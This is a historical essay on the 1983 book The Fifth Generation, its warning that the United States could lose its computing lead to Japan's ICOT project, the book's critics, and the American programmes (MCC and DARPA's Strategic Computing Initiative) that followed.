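# The 1983 warning that America could become a "post-industrial agrarian society"

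## What did The Fifth Generation warn of, and what did it propose?

*The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* is a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. It is about the Fifth Generation project, a research programme that the Japanese government launched in 1982 to build computers that draw inferences from stored knowledge. Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing to Japan, along with much of its wealth and power, and they called for a national effort in response. People now remember the book mostly for its warning that America could become the "first great post-industrial agrarian society".

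In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the Pentagon's machine-intelligence programme of those years, Roland (2002) traces much of the alarm in Congress over Japanese computing to *The Fifth Generation*.

### The authors and their moment

Feigenbaum trained under Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he recalls a January 1956 class where Simon announced that he and a colleague had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. The interviewer calls Feigenbaum the father of expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field by applying rules and facts gathered from human specialists. By 1983 such programs could make certain medical diagnoses, propose ways to synthesise chemical compounds and predict the location of geological deposits, according to *The Fifth Generation*, Thornburq's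 (1983) column on the book in the home-computing magazine COMPUTE!.

These programs rested on what Feigenbaum called the knowledge principle, that intelligent behaviour comes from specific, deep knowledge of a subject and not just from reasoning power. In her memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck writes that the Japanese had based their next generation of machines on this principle. So Feigenbaum was warning his country about a foreign project that had taken up his own idea. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, described him as a cofounder of two companies that sold artificial intelligence software, and Roland notes that his research had long drawn on Defense Department funds. A big federal programme would have helped his laboratory and probably his companies, though that doesn't settle whether he was right.

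McCorduck had already written a history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. *The Fifth Generation* began in the spring of 1982, when Feigenbaum phoned to tell her that the Japanese were putting large resources into the next generation of AI. Her agent sent a proposal to sixteen publishers and held an auction, and some of the bidders had turned down her earlier book. She attributes their new interest partly to timing, since several books of the early 1980s claimed that the Japanese had outsmarted Americans in manufacturing and trade, and hers would extend the claim to computers.

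The fear had recent precedents in memory chips and cars. During the 1970s Japanese firms came to dominate the market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, with the help of a research project that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded and coordinated. MITI hoped to repeat that success across the whole computer industry, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009). In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told the head of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to look at what the Japanese "have done to us in the automotive industry". He expected them to do the same in computers.

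### What Japan had planned

Japan made its plans public in October 1981. In *The fifth generation*, a version of their argument for the magazine Creative Computing, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) put the government's planned spending at about $450 million over ten years. They called this seed money because the government expected participating firms to match it and perhaps double it. If "double" refers to the firms' own share, the total comes to between $900 million and $1.35 billion. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which was to run the project, opened in Tokyo on 14 April 1982.

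The goal was a computer that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. Like an expert system, its design combined a store of knowledge with a set of procedures for reasoning with it. A typical piece of knowledge is a rule, such as Thornburq's example that if the temperature is over 400 degrees, the boiler must be turned down. To solve a problem, the machine searches for a rule whose "if" part fits the case, draws the conclusion, and searches again with that conclusion added. When there are very many rules, most of the work is searching, and a conventional computer is too slow because it carries out one instruction at a time.

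ICOT planned to have many processors work in parallel and to program them in the style of Prolog, a European logic programming language in which the programmer writes logical statements and the computer derives what follows from them. Engineers measured the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one if-then step. Thornburg gives about 100 for an Apple II and no more than 100,000 for the big computers of the day. ICOT aimed to reach up to a billion within a decade, ten thousand times the speed of the best existing machines.

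When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited the project in August 1982, they found forty researchers at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a remote machine. Several hundred scientists were eventually to take part. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was in his mid-forties and had insisted that everyone else be under thirty-five. His researchers came on three-year loans from eight electronics firms and two national laboratories, and not all of the firms were willing. At Hitachi, McCorduck heard that MITI had "made them do it" and that the company would gladly take up AI only once IBM did, but NEC was determined to make the project succeed. When the hardware group offered Fuchi a two-year plan for a prototype, which the group already thought reckless, he told them to do it in eighteen months.

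McCorduck recalls that the whole thing struck her at the time as "terribly fragile", but the book is much more confident. *The Fifth Generation* granted that the Japanese lacked experience in software and in knowledge engineering, the craft of turning what an expert knows into a program. But it argued that their odds were better than sceptics supposed, because Japan had understood where wealth would come from next.

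### The argument, step by step

*The Fifth Generation*'s first premise is that information and knowledge will make nations rich, as land, labour and capital did in Adam Smith's time. *Knowware* (2007), a paper on the knowledge industry, quotes the book's prediction that knowledge will be "a salable commodity like food and oil". The book's main example was Japan, which had half the population of the United States on an area a little smaller than Montana, with very little arable land and almost no natural resources. Its people still lived better than those of nearly any oil exporter. Despite their resources, the oil exporters had ended up with wasted revenues, inflation and stalled industry.

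The Fifth Generation next claims that reasoning machines multiply the value of knowledge. Most workers in rich countries, from professionals to billing clerks, already worked with information in some form, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected the new machines to raise their productivity "by orders of magnitude". In their comparison with transport, the computers of 1983 were at the stage of the bicycle. Driving at forty miles an hour is only ten times as fast as walking at four, yet it changed how people live, and so did the next tenfold increase, to the jet.

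The third premise is that whoever leads in this technology gains a decisive advantage. Japan would use better knowledge to design ordinary goods and so dominate conventional markets too, and control of the machines would give it bargaining power over every industry that came to depend on them. *The Fifth Generation* extends the point to war. I think this is the most important premise, but the book mostly asserts it rather than arguing for it.

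*The Fifth Generation* says that knowledge technology turns its holder's small advantage into a large and finally decisive one, but it doesn't show why a rival couldn't buy or copy the machines a year or two later. The book also describes Japan packaging knowledge and selling it abroad, which suggests that a rival could.

Fourth, Japan had a plan, Britain and France were drawing up theirs, and the United States, which had pioneered the technology, had none. Finally, the market would not fill the gap. Computing power doubled and its price halved about every two years, so a country that waited would fall far behind. IBM was the company best placed to act, and McCorduck recalls that she and Feigenbaum criticized it harshly in the book for its long-standing aversion to artificial intelligence. *The great race*, an August 1983 review in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that Feigenbaum and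 McCorduck also complained that Americans disliked group projects and were wary of any government role in what had been private business.

If all five premises held, the United States needed a plan at once. "We can decide when we shall participate, not if," the authors wrote.

### The agrarian society

The famous phrase describes the country that loses this contest. It usually circulates as "first great post-industrial agrarian society", but a full quotation with a page number should come from the book itself. Early accounts are imprecise about the wording. Weizenbaum quotes a related idea verbatim, "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century", but paraphrases the rest as the conversion of the United States to "an agrarian nation". A forum comment that HN Books reproduces places the line in testimony to Congress instead of the book, and says Feigenbaum was asking for a laboratory that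 he would head. This is weak evidence of what anyone said, because it is one person's memory from decades later.

The "post-industrial agrarian society" seems best read as a conditional warning in a mocking tone rather than a forecast, though how much of it was a joke is uncertain. Weizenbaum presents it as what Americans must be prepared to witness if they refuse to join in. A conditional warning also fits the closing pages, where The Fifth Generation says it has "resisted calling this a crisis" and prefers to treat the Japanese challenge as an opportunity. The word "wimpish" suggests a joke, and McCorduck admits to putting levity into the book, including a robot companion for the elderly that some reviewers took seriously. The agrarian future may have been a wry last entry in the book's list of national options, but the Monitor's summary of that list doesn't include it.

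The phrase "post-industrial agrarian society" may be a joke about the sociologist Daniel Bell's term "post-industrial society". Bell meant an economy that rests more on services and theoretical knowledge than on manufacturing, with universities and research institutes as its central institutions and human capital as its main resource. An agrarian society is what came before industry. The essay *The Third Technological Revolution* describes the factory system as the replacement for an agrarian way of life, and puts farmers at under 4 percent of the American labour force, down from 50 percent in 1900. Feigenbaum and McCorduck give 3 percent, down from nearly 40, and they expected factory work to shrink in the same way, from 25 percent of the workforce to 4 or 5 percent in less than fifty years.

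A "post-industrial agrarian society" would therefore have moved beyond manufacturing without developing a knowledge economy. Since 3 percent of Americans already grew the country's food, the phrase can't literally mean a return to farming, and it more plausibly describes trade. America would sell crops and buy its machines, and increasingly its expertise, from Japan. It would then resemble the oil exporters in the book's comparison, which are rich in natural resources but depend on other countries for technology and expertise.

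### A lead lost "at the rate of one day per day"

According to the Monitor, *The Fifth Generation* estimated that the United States was two to three years ahead in the necessary technology and warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day." McCorduck places publication around April 1983, so at that rate the lead would be gone between the spring of 1985 and the spring of 1986.

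The arithmetic behind the slogan in *The Fifth Generation* works only if the United States makes no progress. If Japan at its current pace would need L years to reach America's present position, and America advances at a fraction f of that pace, Japan catches up after L / (1 − f) years. With a lead of two to three years, America stays ahead for four to six years at half the Japanese pace, until 1987 at the earliest. At nine-tenths of the pace the lead lasts twenty to thirty years, and at an equal pace Japan never catches up.

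An estimate of zero is hard to believe. The same review mentions American companies that were already hurrying to build fifth-generation machines, and Weizenbaum puts DARPA's past spending on computer research at around $500 million, slightly more than the Japanese government had announced for its whole decade. The calculation also assumes that both countries were pursuing the same line of development, so that the gap between them could be measured in days. If ICOT had chosen a poor design, its progress would not have reduced the American lead. *The Fifth Generation* itself puts the Japanese advantage much later than 1986, "perhaps by the middle of the next decade". The daily countdown is therefore best read as a complaint about the lack of a plan.

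### The options, and the laboratory

The Monitor gives the choices that Feigenbaum and McCorduck set before the country:

- do nothing in particular, and muddle through;
- form industrial consortia to meet the challenge;
- enter a joint venture with the Japanese;
- concentrate on software alone, where America was strongest;
- create a national laboratory to promote knowledge technology, the authors' name for machines and methods that store knowledge and reason with it.

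The Fifth Generation strongly favoured the laboratory, and its premises more or less forced that choice. Muddling through was the behaviour it criticised, and a consortium would depend on companies that had so far shown little appetite for the work. A joint venture would share an advantage that The Fifth Generation considered decisive. The software option was the most interesting of those rejected, because it would have exploited a real Japanese weakness. But it would have left the new parallel hardware to ICOT, and The Fifth Generation argued that hardware and software had to develop together if the machines were to reason at useful speed.

 

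Weizenbaum says *The Fifth Generation* recommended an American project as large as the one that put a man on the moon, and *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a newspaper review, likewise describes a centrally planned national drive on the scale of the space programme. Apollo cost tens of billions of dollars, so if the comparison was meant at all literally, the proposed response was many times larger than the Japanese effort that had prompted it. The reviews give much less detail about how the laboratory would work. The Monitor names its purpose but gives no budget, staffing or governing body. The magazine version of *The Fifth Generation* leaves even the choice of institution open and urges only that "whatever plan is chosen" show qualities such as optimism, pragmatism and audacity.

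The federal role in The Fifth Generation is clearest in its six-page chapter on defence, whose reasoning Weizenbaum sets out. Feigenbaum and McCorduck pointed to a recent air battle in which Israel shot down seventy-nine Syrian aircraft without loss. They credited the result largely to human management of electronic warfare and predicted that computers would take over that work. They argued that precise, intelligent weapons would save money because an army would need fewer of them. They also wanted the Defense Department to have early access to the technology and the power to shape it to military needs, and they worried that Japan might get it, given what they called the country's "casual attitude toward secrecy" in technical matters. A Pentagon official had told them that the department would pay for an American Fifth Generation project if someone could think of a good defence application.

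Feigenbaum took the case to the House science committee, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing". Roland recounts that he also recommended an existing agency, his long-time patron DARPA, as one possible vehicle for the American response, and compared it to MITI.

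## How did reviewers and computer scientists answer the book?

Newspaper and magazine reviewers mostly liked *The Fifth Generation* and believed its warning. The prominent computer scientists John McCarthy and Joseph Weizenbaum were much less impressed. McCarthy thought nobody could schedule the discoveries Japan's project needed, and Weizenbaum objected to nearly everything about the book, including its hopeful vision of the future.

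### The favourable notices

In August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor recommended the book as "highly useful" to anyone interested in "this crucial race". Its reviewer took the race for granted and asked only whether the Japanese could produce the machines first.

*Fifth Generation (Book Review)* (Schlossstein, 1983), written for the Dallas Morning News, made the most detailed case for believing the warning. Schlossstein had spent more than six years in Japan with a Wall Street firm, and his novel about the country's drive for high-tech supremacy was due out that October. Japan's industrial record persuaded him. Since 1868 its governments had picked strategic industries and overtaken the West in one after another, first in shipbuilding and textiles and later in cars and memory chips. He also accepted two of the book's fallback arguments, that even a failed project would produce valuable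 spin-offs and that national defence alone was reason enough to take AI seriously. He criticised the book's organisation. Readers had to get almost halfway through before learning how AI systems work, and the chapter on industrial policy, which he thought the most important subject, was only three pages long and came at the back.

The record is decent evidence that Japan could manufacture well. But in most of those industries other countries had already invented the product, whereas nobody had yet built the kind of machine ICOT wanted. Schlossstein also wrote that Japan already led in artificial intelligence, although Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves put the United States two to three years ahead. The spin-off argument makes the warning hard to test, because failure of the Tokyo project would support the warning almost as much as success would.

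In the magazine COMPUTE!, Thornburg told readers that the book was a call to arms, not a "scare" book in favour of trade barriers. Neil Birss also used the phrase "call to arms" in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. In *Computers that think in Japanese?* he called the book a polemic that achieved its aim, though he found the technical explanation thin. He then applied the argument to New Zealand, which was already a little like the agrarian society in the warning. New Zealanders, he wrote, tended to feel that investing in farming was more wholesome than investing in industry, and their traditional exports could no longer maintain their standard of living.

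Brian Pankuch reviewed the book for a chemistry educators' newsletter in 1984 and asked whether losing to Japan would be so bad. Japanese cars and electronics had displaced workers but also given consumers more choice. Feigenbaum and McCorduck convinced him that this contest was different, partly because he and his readers might be the ones to lose their jobs. His wife declined to read the book because she had a Brownie troop to organise, and he conceded that a ten-year competition is hard to take seriously.

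John Gilbert, a British home-computer columnist, was less enthusiastic. He accused Feigenbaum and McCorduck of "information paranoia" and thought their idea of AI amounted to a machine that stores a great deal of data and returns it in any format. He still found the book interesting and digestible.

### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s and worked at Stanford, as Feigenbaum did. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, written for the April issue of the magazine Reason, McCarthy (1984) called building ICOT's parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that it would succeed. He was much less sure about ICOT's larger goal of moving computing towards the intelligent processing of knowledge. The Japanese had not defined how intelligent the machines would be or what people would use them for.

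Some of the goals also required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. McCarthy's example was his own field, common-sense reasoning, which covers the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, such as knowing that a dropped glass will fall. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on it and was told "no-one". He also doubted that engineers on three-year loans from computer companies were the right people for it.

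This objection weakens the book's argument more than a complaint about ICOT's staffing would. If the decisive step is a discovery that could come next year or in thirty years, nobody can say that one country is two or three years ahead of another, or that a country is losing a day per day, as the slogan claims.

McCarthy attributed much of the alarm to timing. Journalists had tired of the energy crisis, Western industry was stagnating, and AI was getting the burst of publicity it seemed to get every seven years. He granted that this one had more substance, because companies were now paying for expert systems. But Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their governments, in language suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. In notes kept with the full text of his review, he wrote, "It isn't a struggle to the death," and added that writers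 conventionally threaten readers with death to hold their attention.

In a September 1983 draft, McCarthy also pointed out that ICOT held open conferences in English, published a journal in English and welcomed foreign scientists. He dropped the passage from the finished review, which is a pity, because it bears directly on the book's claim that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. ICOT was unlikely to keep a lasting monopoly on methods it published.

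McCarthy thought the moon landing was a poor model for American AI research. Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan from the start, needed no new scientific discoveries, and ruthlessly cut whatever didn't serve the plan. He thought this approach would be disastrous in a field where nobody can tell which research will matter. A single government plan imposed on industry might reflect the ideas of whichever group had the best political skills. He recalled that the integrated circuits of the 1980s developed from an approach the government had declined to support in 1960. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among the proposals, and he welcomed industry consortia as another source of money for basic research.

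The integrated circuit is only one case, and Japan's government had recently helped its firms win in memory chips. The two examples are compatible because the chip makers knew what they were trying to build, while ICOT didn't know this for its harder goals. McCarthy's remedy would also have suited his own research about as well as a national laboratory would have suited Feigenbaum's.

McCarthy did see problems in America. He complained that the hope of quick applications had drawn too many students away from basic research, and joked that an American answer to ICOT's forty engineers would be twenty engineers and twenty lawyers. He also credited Feigenbaum and McCorduck with being "properly cautious" about what kind of American project they wanted. This is hard to reconcile with Birss, who understood them to want a centrally planned national drive. Weizenbaum's reading fits McCarthy's better,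 because Weizenbaum compared the proposal with Apollo only in scale, and a large programme need not follow a fixed plan.

Other researchers worried about the publicity too. Fehling (1983), in *Reviews of Books*, opened a new review column in AI Magazine by assessing *The Fifth Generation*, which he called a best seller "at least around Palo Alto". He wrote that the public's impression of AI could affect researchers' ability to do the work they wanted. In a panel discussion that Schank, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (1985) published in the same magazine, Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than a few years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. In his worst case, the Fifth Generation project achieved nothing and every AI start-up failed.

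### Weizenbaum's attack

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later became a well-known critic of his own field. His review in The New York Review of Books, dated 27 October 1983, begins with a quiz. He quotes a passage warning that intellectuals who ignore "this new instrument", the computer, will end up in a museum, living on the charity of those who understand the revolution. He replaces the three quoted words with "XXX" and asks readers to fill them in. He suggests that readers who chose "national socialism" could take the speaker for Goebbels at the Berlin book burning of 1933, and that with other substitutions the revolution might be that of Marx, Pinochet or Stalin.

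His view of the technical prospects was close to McCarthy's. He expected Japan to build some remarkable hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American designs, and he thought the chances of machines that reason and understand in the ordinary sense were "very dim". He reminded readers that Allen Newell and Feigenbaum's teacher, Herbert Simon, had announced in 1958 that machines that think, learn and create already existed.

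Weizenbaum was the only one of these reviewers to question whether winning was worth it. He mainly objected to being told that there was no choice. Feigenbaum and McCorduck presented the agrarian future as the only alternative to the new machines, and he replied that perhaps people ought to consider "that and other alternatives". He asked what the extra productivity would produce besides video games, fancier televisions and smarter weapons, how displaced workers would feed their families, and who would pay.

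Weizenbaum also charged that the book gave only military reasons for an American project. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had promised "other compelling reasons", but he found none in the forty pages that followed. The charge is unfair to the book as a whole, whose argument is largely about national wealth. Before counting the reasons, Weizenbaum had set aside the loss of a market that America dominated. His narrower point is stronger, because when Feigenbaum and McCorduck discussed who would pay, they turned to the Pentagon. He told students at the AI laboratories of MIT and Stanford that the end use of their work would very probably be military, whatever euphemisms described their projects.

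Weizenbaum's most specific complaints in his review were about the book's scholarship. According to the book, the mathematician John von Neumann's last published work was "a long argument that computers would never exhibit intelligence". The book gave no reference, and Weizenbaum knew of no such document. Von Neumann's last published work was about the nervous system. When asked whether computers could exhibit intelligence, he usually answered that if someone described precisely what a computer should do, someone else could program it to do that. The book also sorted the arguments against machine intelligence into four categories without naming a serious proponent of any of them.

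Weizenbaum also called it nonsense to claim, as the book did, that a computer "produces information". A machine that adds 2 and 5 to get 7 has lost information, since nobody can recover the two numbers from the answer. He was right in the technical sense. If a program computes a fixed function f of an input X, then H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), where H is Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, so the output can't carry more information than the input. But a doctor may learn something from a diagnosis that followed from facts already on file, and the authors could have said they meant only this.

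### The reply, and the geriatric robot

On 8 December 1983 the magazine printed an exchange with Weizenbaum that opens with a jokey open letter from Feigenbaum and McCorduck to "our old pal". They said that Weizenbaum's friends in computer science found his complaints boring, and that he couldn't tell "an obvious sendup" from the real thing. The send-up was the geriatric robot, a machine that would bathe and feed old people and listen to their stories without tiring of them.

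The letter contains one real argument. The authors proposed replacing the computer with "reading and writing" in every passage that Weizenbaum had quoted. A warning that intellectuals can't do without literacy would be true, and nobody would take its author for Goebbels, so the quiz shows very little. Weizenbaum ignored this argument in his rejoinder, but he pointed out that the authors had not supplied the von Neumann reference, named the critics they alluded to, or defended the claim that computers produce information. Their letter also did not address the military reasons or whether Americans had a choice. They called only the robot a joke. They could have defended the agrarian line in the same way but didn't, although a letter that skipped so much is weak evidence of what they meant by that line.

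The robot seems to have been a serious idea presented comically. In *Japan Wakes the World Up to AI*, a chapter of her 2019 memoir, McCorduck says that she had used it to make college students laugh and put it in because the book was getting "tech-heavy". Feigenbaum had doubts and the editor cut it, but she restored it. The passage fits her account, since it assures readers that the robot won't slip them "a little something to speed the inevitable". But she also thought the robot suited Japan's plans for elder care, and elsewhere in the memoir she describes it as a proposal that AI do something useful.

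Weizenbaum answered in 1983 that people could and would build even the book's parody of a robot caregiver, and that it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described. He was right that people would build one. McCorduck reports that some twenty years later a Carnegie Mellon robot called Nursebot Pearl was reminding nursing-home residents to take their medicine. She welcomed such machines, writing "Sign me up" when she was in her seventies.

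McCorduck's memory of the review is less reliable. Her memoir says that it compared the authors with "Mussolini, Hitler, and Pinochet", but of those three only Pinochet appears in the printed text. Her 1983 letter had correctly named Goebbels and Stalin. She also says that the robot shocked Weizenbaum most, but he gave far more space to weapons and scholarship. When they met in Austria in 1984, she told him that her husband's aunts, uncles and cousins had died in the Holocaust, and by her account he could only repeat "Well".

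### IBM

The book had criticised IBM for its aversion to AI, and people at the company responded mostly at parties. McCorduck's memoir is the only source here for what they said. In April 1983 Ralph Gomory, the senior vice-president for science and research, told her that IBM had no corporate bias against AI, although it had seen little potential in symbolic reasoning programs until a few years earlier. He pointed to its work on robotics and speech recognition. He also called the Japanese challenge a life and death struggle, a view closer to the book's than to McCarthy's.

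McCorduck doubted the denial. A legislative assistant in Washington had told her weeks earlier that IBM would support large government spending on new computers as long as nobody called them AI machines. At the same party Alan Hoffman, an IBM researcher, called the achievements of expert systems "puny". In 1984 another IBM vice-president, whom she doesn't name, came to a party in his honour at her home and repeatedly needled her for thinking that "the Japanese are going to take it all". Gomory invited her to see IBM's main research laboratory. She went, and revised what the paperback said about the company.

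## What did the United States do, and what became of the Japanese project?

The United States apparently never built the national laboratory that Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted. It did get a private research consortium in Texas and a Pentagon programme that spent a billion dollars, but planning for both began before the book came out. In Tokyo, ICOT reached its planned range of computing speeds but then found little demand for its machines.

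### MCC

American industry chose the consortium, one of the options in *The Fifth Generation*. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando early in 1982. Roland traces the meeting partly to Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, who had learned of the Japanese plan and started writing to company presidents. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, a history from the mid-1990s, Norris won over reluctant partners by reminding them of the Fifth Generation project. The partners formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

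Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency, became MCC's first president on 21 January 1983, according to Texas State University's *Bobby Ray Inman*. Texas won the headquarters for Austin by offering a $22 million building for a dollar a year in rent. The mayor of Atlanta said, "I gather Texas bought it." Counts of the first members range from ten to nineteen, probably because firms kept joining until MCC opened that September. The first members included Digital Equipment, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices. IBM and AT&T declined to join. One explanation Roland reports is that recent antitrust cases had left them wary of any joint venture.

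Members paid an entry fee and then subscribed to the research programmes they wanted, in return for three years of exclusive rights to any patents. By 1985 the research budget was close to $70 million a year. It was about $55 million in the early 1990s, nearly all of it private, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). Congress helped by passing the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which relaxed the antitrust rules on joint research. Roland says legislation that year cut the damages a consortium's members could face by two-thirds. More than 173 consortia had registered by 1991.

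MCC worked on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. The packaging group did best, developing better ways to mount several chips together and connect them. The design group wrote most of its tools in LISP, the favourite language of American AI researchers, but none of the member companies adopted it. MCC also paid for Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down the millions of everyday facts that people take for granted. McCarthy had found nobody at ICOT doing this kind of common-sense work. After Cyc had been funded for ten years, Texas Monthly couldn't tell whether it was a waste of time or would change the world.

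The main difficulty was getting results back to the companies. The founders had expected members to lend their researchers for a few years, as the Japanese firms did at ICOT, so that the researchers would bring the ideas back with them. But the members wouldn't lend their best people, and nobody in Austin had MITI's power to make them. Inman hired about 90 percent of his researchers from outside. Reports sent to the companies went unused. One company wouldn't pay for an employee to travel from Dallas to Austin to ask about a result that interested him. A Honeywell vice-president said his firm had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it", though that is the view of one disappointed customer.

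Inman left MCC in 1986. By January 1987 Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal had announced they were leaving too, as the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium* (1987) reported. Later chief executives shortened the research timetables, took government contracts and let researchers start their own companies. The board voted to dissolve MCC in June 2000.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

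DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, was closer to what Feigenbaum had asked Congress for, since he had suggested the agency himself. It cost $1,000,417,775.68, a figure Roland obtained through a freedom of information request.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and let the applications follow. His director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never fund that without something concrete to look at. The final plan of October 1983 therefore included a demonstration for each of the armed services.

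The army's project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The plan called for a driverless scout that could cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles and report what it saw. It would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could process 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and processed 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle passed obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987, but DARPA later cancelled it. Carnegie Mellon University kept developing a related vehicle, NavLab. Roland judged in 2002 that the NavLabs far surpassed any driverless vehicle of 1983 but still couldn't do what the plan had promised.

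The air force was to get the Pilot's Associate, a computer that would advise a fighter pilot in real time. DARPA cancelled this project as well, after it had produced some useful components.

The navy's battle management system worked. One of its expert systems tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific, and by 1987 it did in ninety minutes what took the fleet's staff about fifteen hours. A second went to sea on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they built it with invented data and the navy put in the real data later. A later logistics program called DART helped plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland repeats a claim that DART alone justified everything the initiative spent on AI, but gives no calculation.

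These results support Feigenbaum's narrower claims fairly well. Expert systems built for one planning task did useful work, and the speech recognition projects met or beat their targets. But DARPA also wanted a general-purpose expert system that programmers could adapt to any problem, and nobody managed to build one. Computer vision also fell well short of its goals. The book's economic argument depended on reasoning machines spreading through every industry, and such machines would be much more like the general-purpose system than like a program that tracks ships.

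The initiative struggled partly because deficit-reduction cuts took almost a third of the main office's Strategic Computing budget in 1986. Some of the demonstration projects never got the parallel computers they expected. By the end of the decade DARPA had largely given up on the goal of machine intelligence and was pursuing very fast computers for scientific calculation. Roland writes that only the accountants noticed when the initiative closed on 30 June 1993.

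Craig Fields's career shows how far Washington still was from having its own MITI. As director of DARPA, he invested agency money in an American firm that Japanese investors were courting. The White House regarded this as industrial policy, which it opposed, and removed him in April 1990. He later ran MCC until March 1994, when his sudden resignation left it "rudderless", according to *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (Werner, 1994).

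### Did the book cause any of this?

The book appeared in the spring of 1983, too late to have started either programme. Norris had held his Orlando meeting about a year earlier, and Inman was already in his job. Kahn took his idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing its plans, and finished a written proposal in September 1982.

Japan's project is more likely than the book to have prompted the American programme. In his 1982 proposal, Kahn cited Japanese competition to justify the budget and called artificial intelligence "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". But he also wanted the programme because he thought chips, parallel machines and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers short of money. In his next draft, in May 1983, he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main threat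 because Cooper wanted a clearer military purpose. The programme itself changed much less, which suggests that fear of Japan was not the main reason for it.

Cooper later said he had come home from Japan thinking that its researchers were well behind and on the wrong technical path. He still used the Japanese threat in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland's project, and he said he had made the trip specifically to gather material for the argument.

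The book mattered most in Congress. Computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Roland says that the House science committee came to share his alarm, and that the argument about Japan did more than any other to win support for the initiative on Capitol Hill. The book was not the only influence there. Influential members were already receptive when Cooper sounded them out, before he had a finished plan. The book had only just come out when Battista, the House staff member who had pointed to the car industry, urged DARPA to spend well over the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

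So the book probably made the money easier to get, and perhaps increased the amount. Roland's own explanation combines Kahn's technical optimism, Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese announcement and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history, cites a similar judgement by the National Research Council, which counted the Fifth Generation project among several Japanese announcements that helped stimulate the American response.

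### What ICOT built

ICOT's engineers first built the Personal Sequential Inference machine, a workstation on which researchers could write logic programs. They then built the Parallel Inference Machines, which spread the work over many processors. They designed KL1, a logic programming language for parallel computers, to program these machines, and even wrote the operating system in it.

In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), Feigenbaum and the MIT computer scientist Howard Shrobe evaluated the project just as it was winding down. Its machines reached 150 million logical inferences a second, 1,500 times the speed of the big computers of 1983. Feigenbaum counted this as within the planned range, though it was well short of ICOT's upper target of one billion. He also called KL1 and its supporting software an excellent system.

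Feigenbaum judged the commercial results much more harshly. ICOT's applications, he found, were demonstrations that nobody put to regular use. The computer manufacturers who had lent their staff became disenchanted because the project produced no stream of programs that customers wanted and relied entirely on a style of programming outside the mainstream. McCarthy had predicted roughly this in 1984. Feigenbaum deserves credit for reporting it so plainly, given what he had said ten years earlier.

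MITI spent ¥57 billion on the project, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 essay by a University of Tokyo researcher for the website Nippon.com. That is about $240 million at the 1983 exchange rate, or $450 million at the 1992 rate, because the yen nearly doubled in value. The announced budget that had alarmed the Americans was $450 million at the rates of the early 1980s, so in yen the government seems to have spent only a little over half of it. DARPA's programme cost at least twice as much as the Japanese project at either exchange rate.

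Fuchi, ICOT's director, thought foreigners had judged the project by the wrong standard. In a 1992 retrospective that KubeDojo summarises, he said early reports had given the world an exaggerated picture. The planners had dropped machine translation and most work on recognising patterns, such as pictures and speech, from the practical goals before the project started. As the director of a disappointing project, Fuchi may have had reason to play down its original goals. But if he was right, Feigenbaum and McCorduck were warning about abilities that ICOT was no longer trying to build.

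The project can be defended as research. Hervé Gallaire, an outside evaluator in 1992, found little practical use and little direct effect on manufacturers, but he praised the technical work on parallel operating systems and on dividing a job among many processors. ICOT gave its software away, and a two-year follow-on project produced a compiler that let KL1 programs run on ordinary Unix computers. This helped the software spread and also meant users no longer needed the special machines that had taken up so much of the effort. ICOT closed in March 1995.

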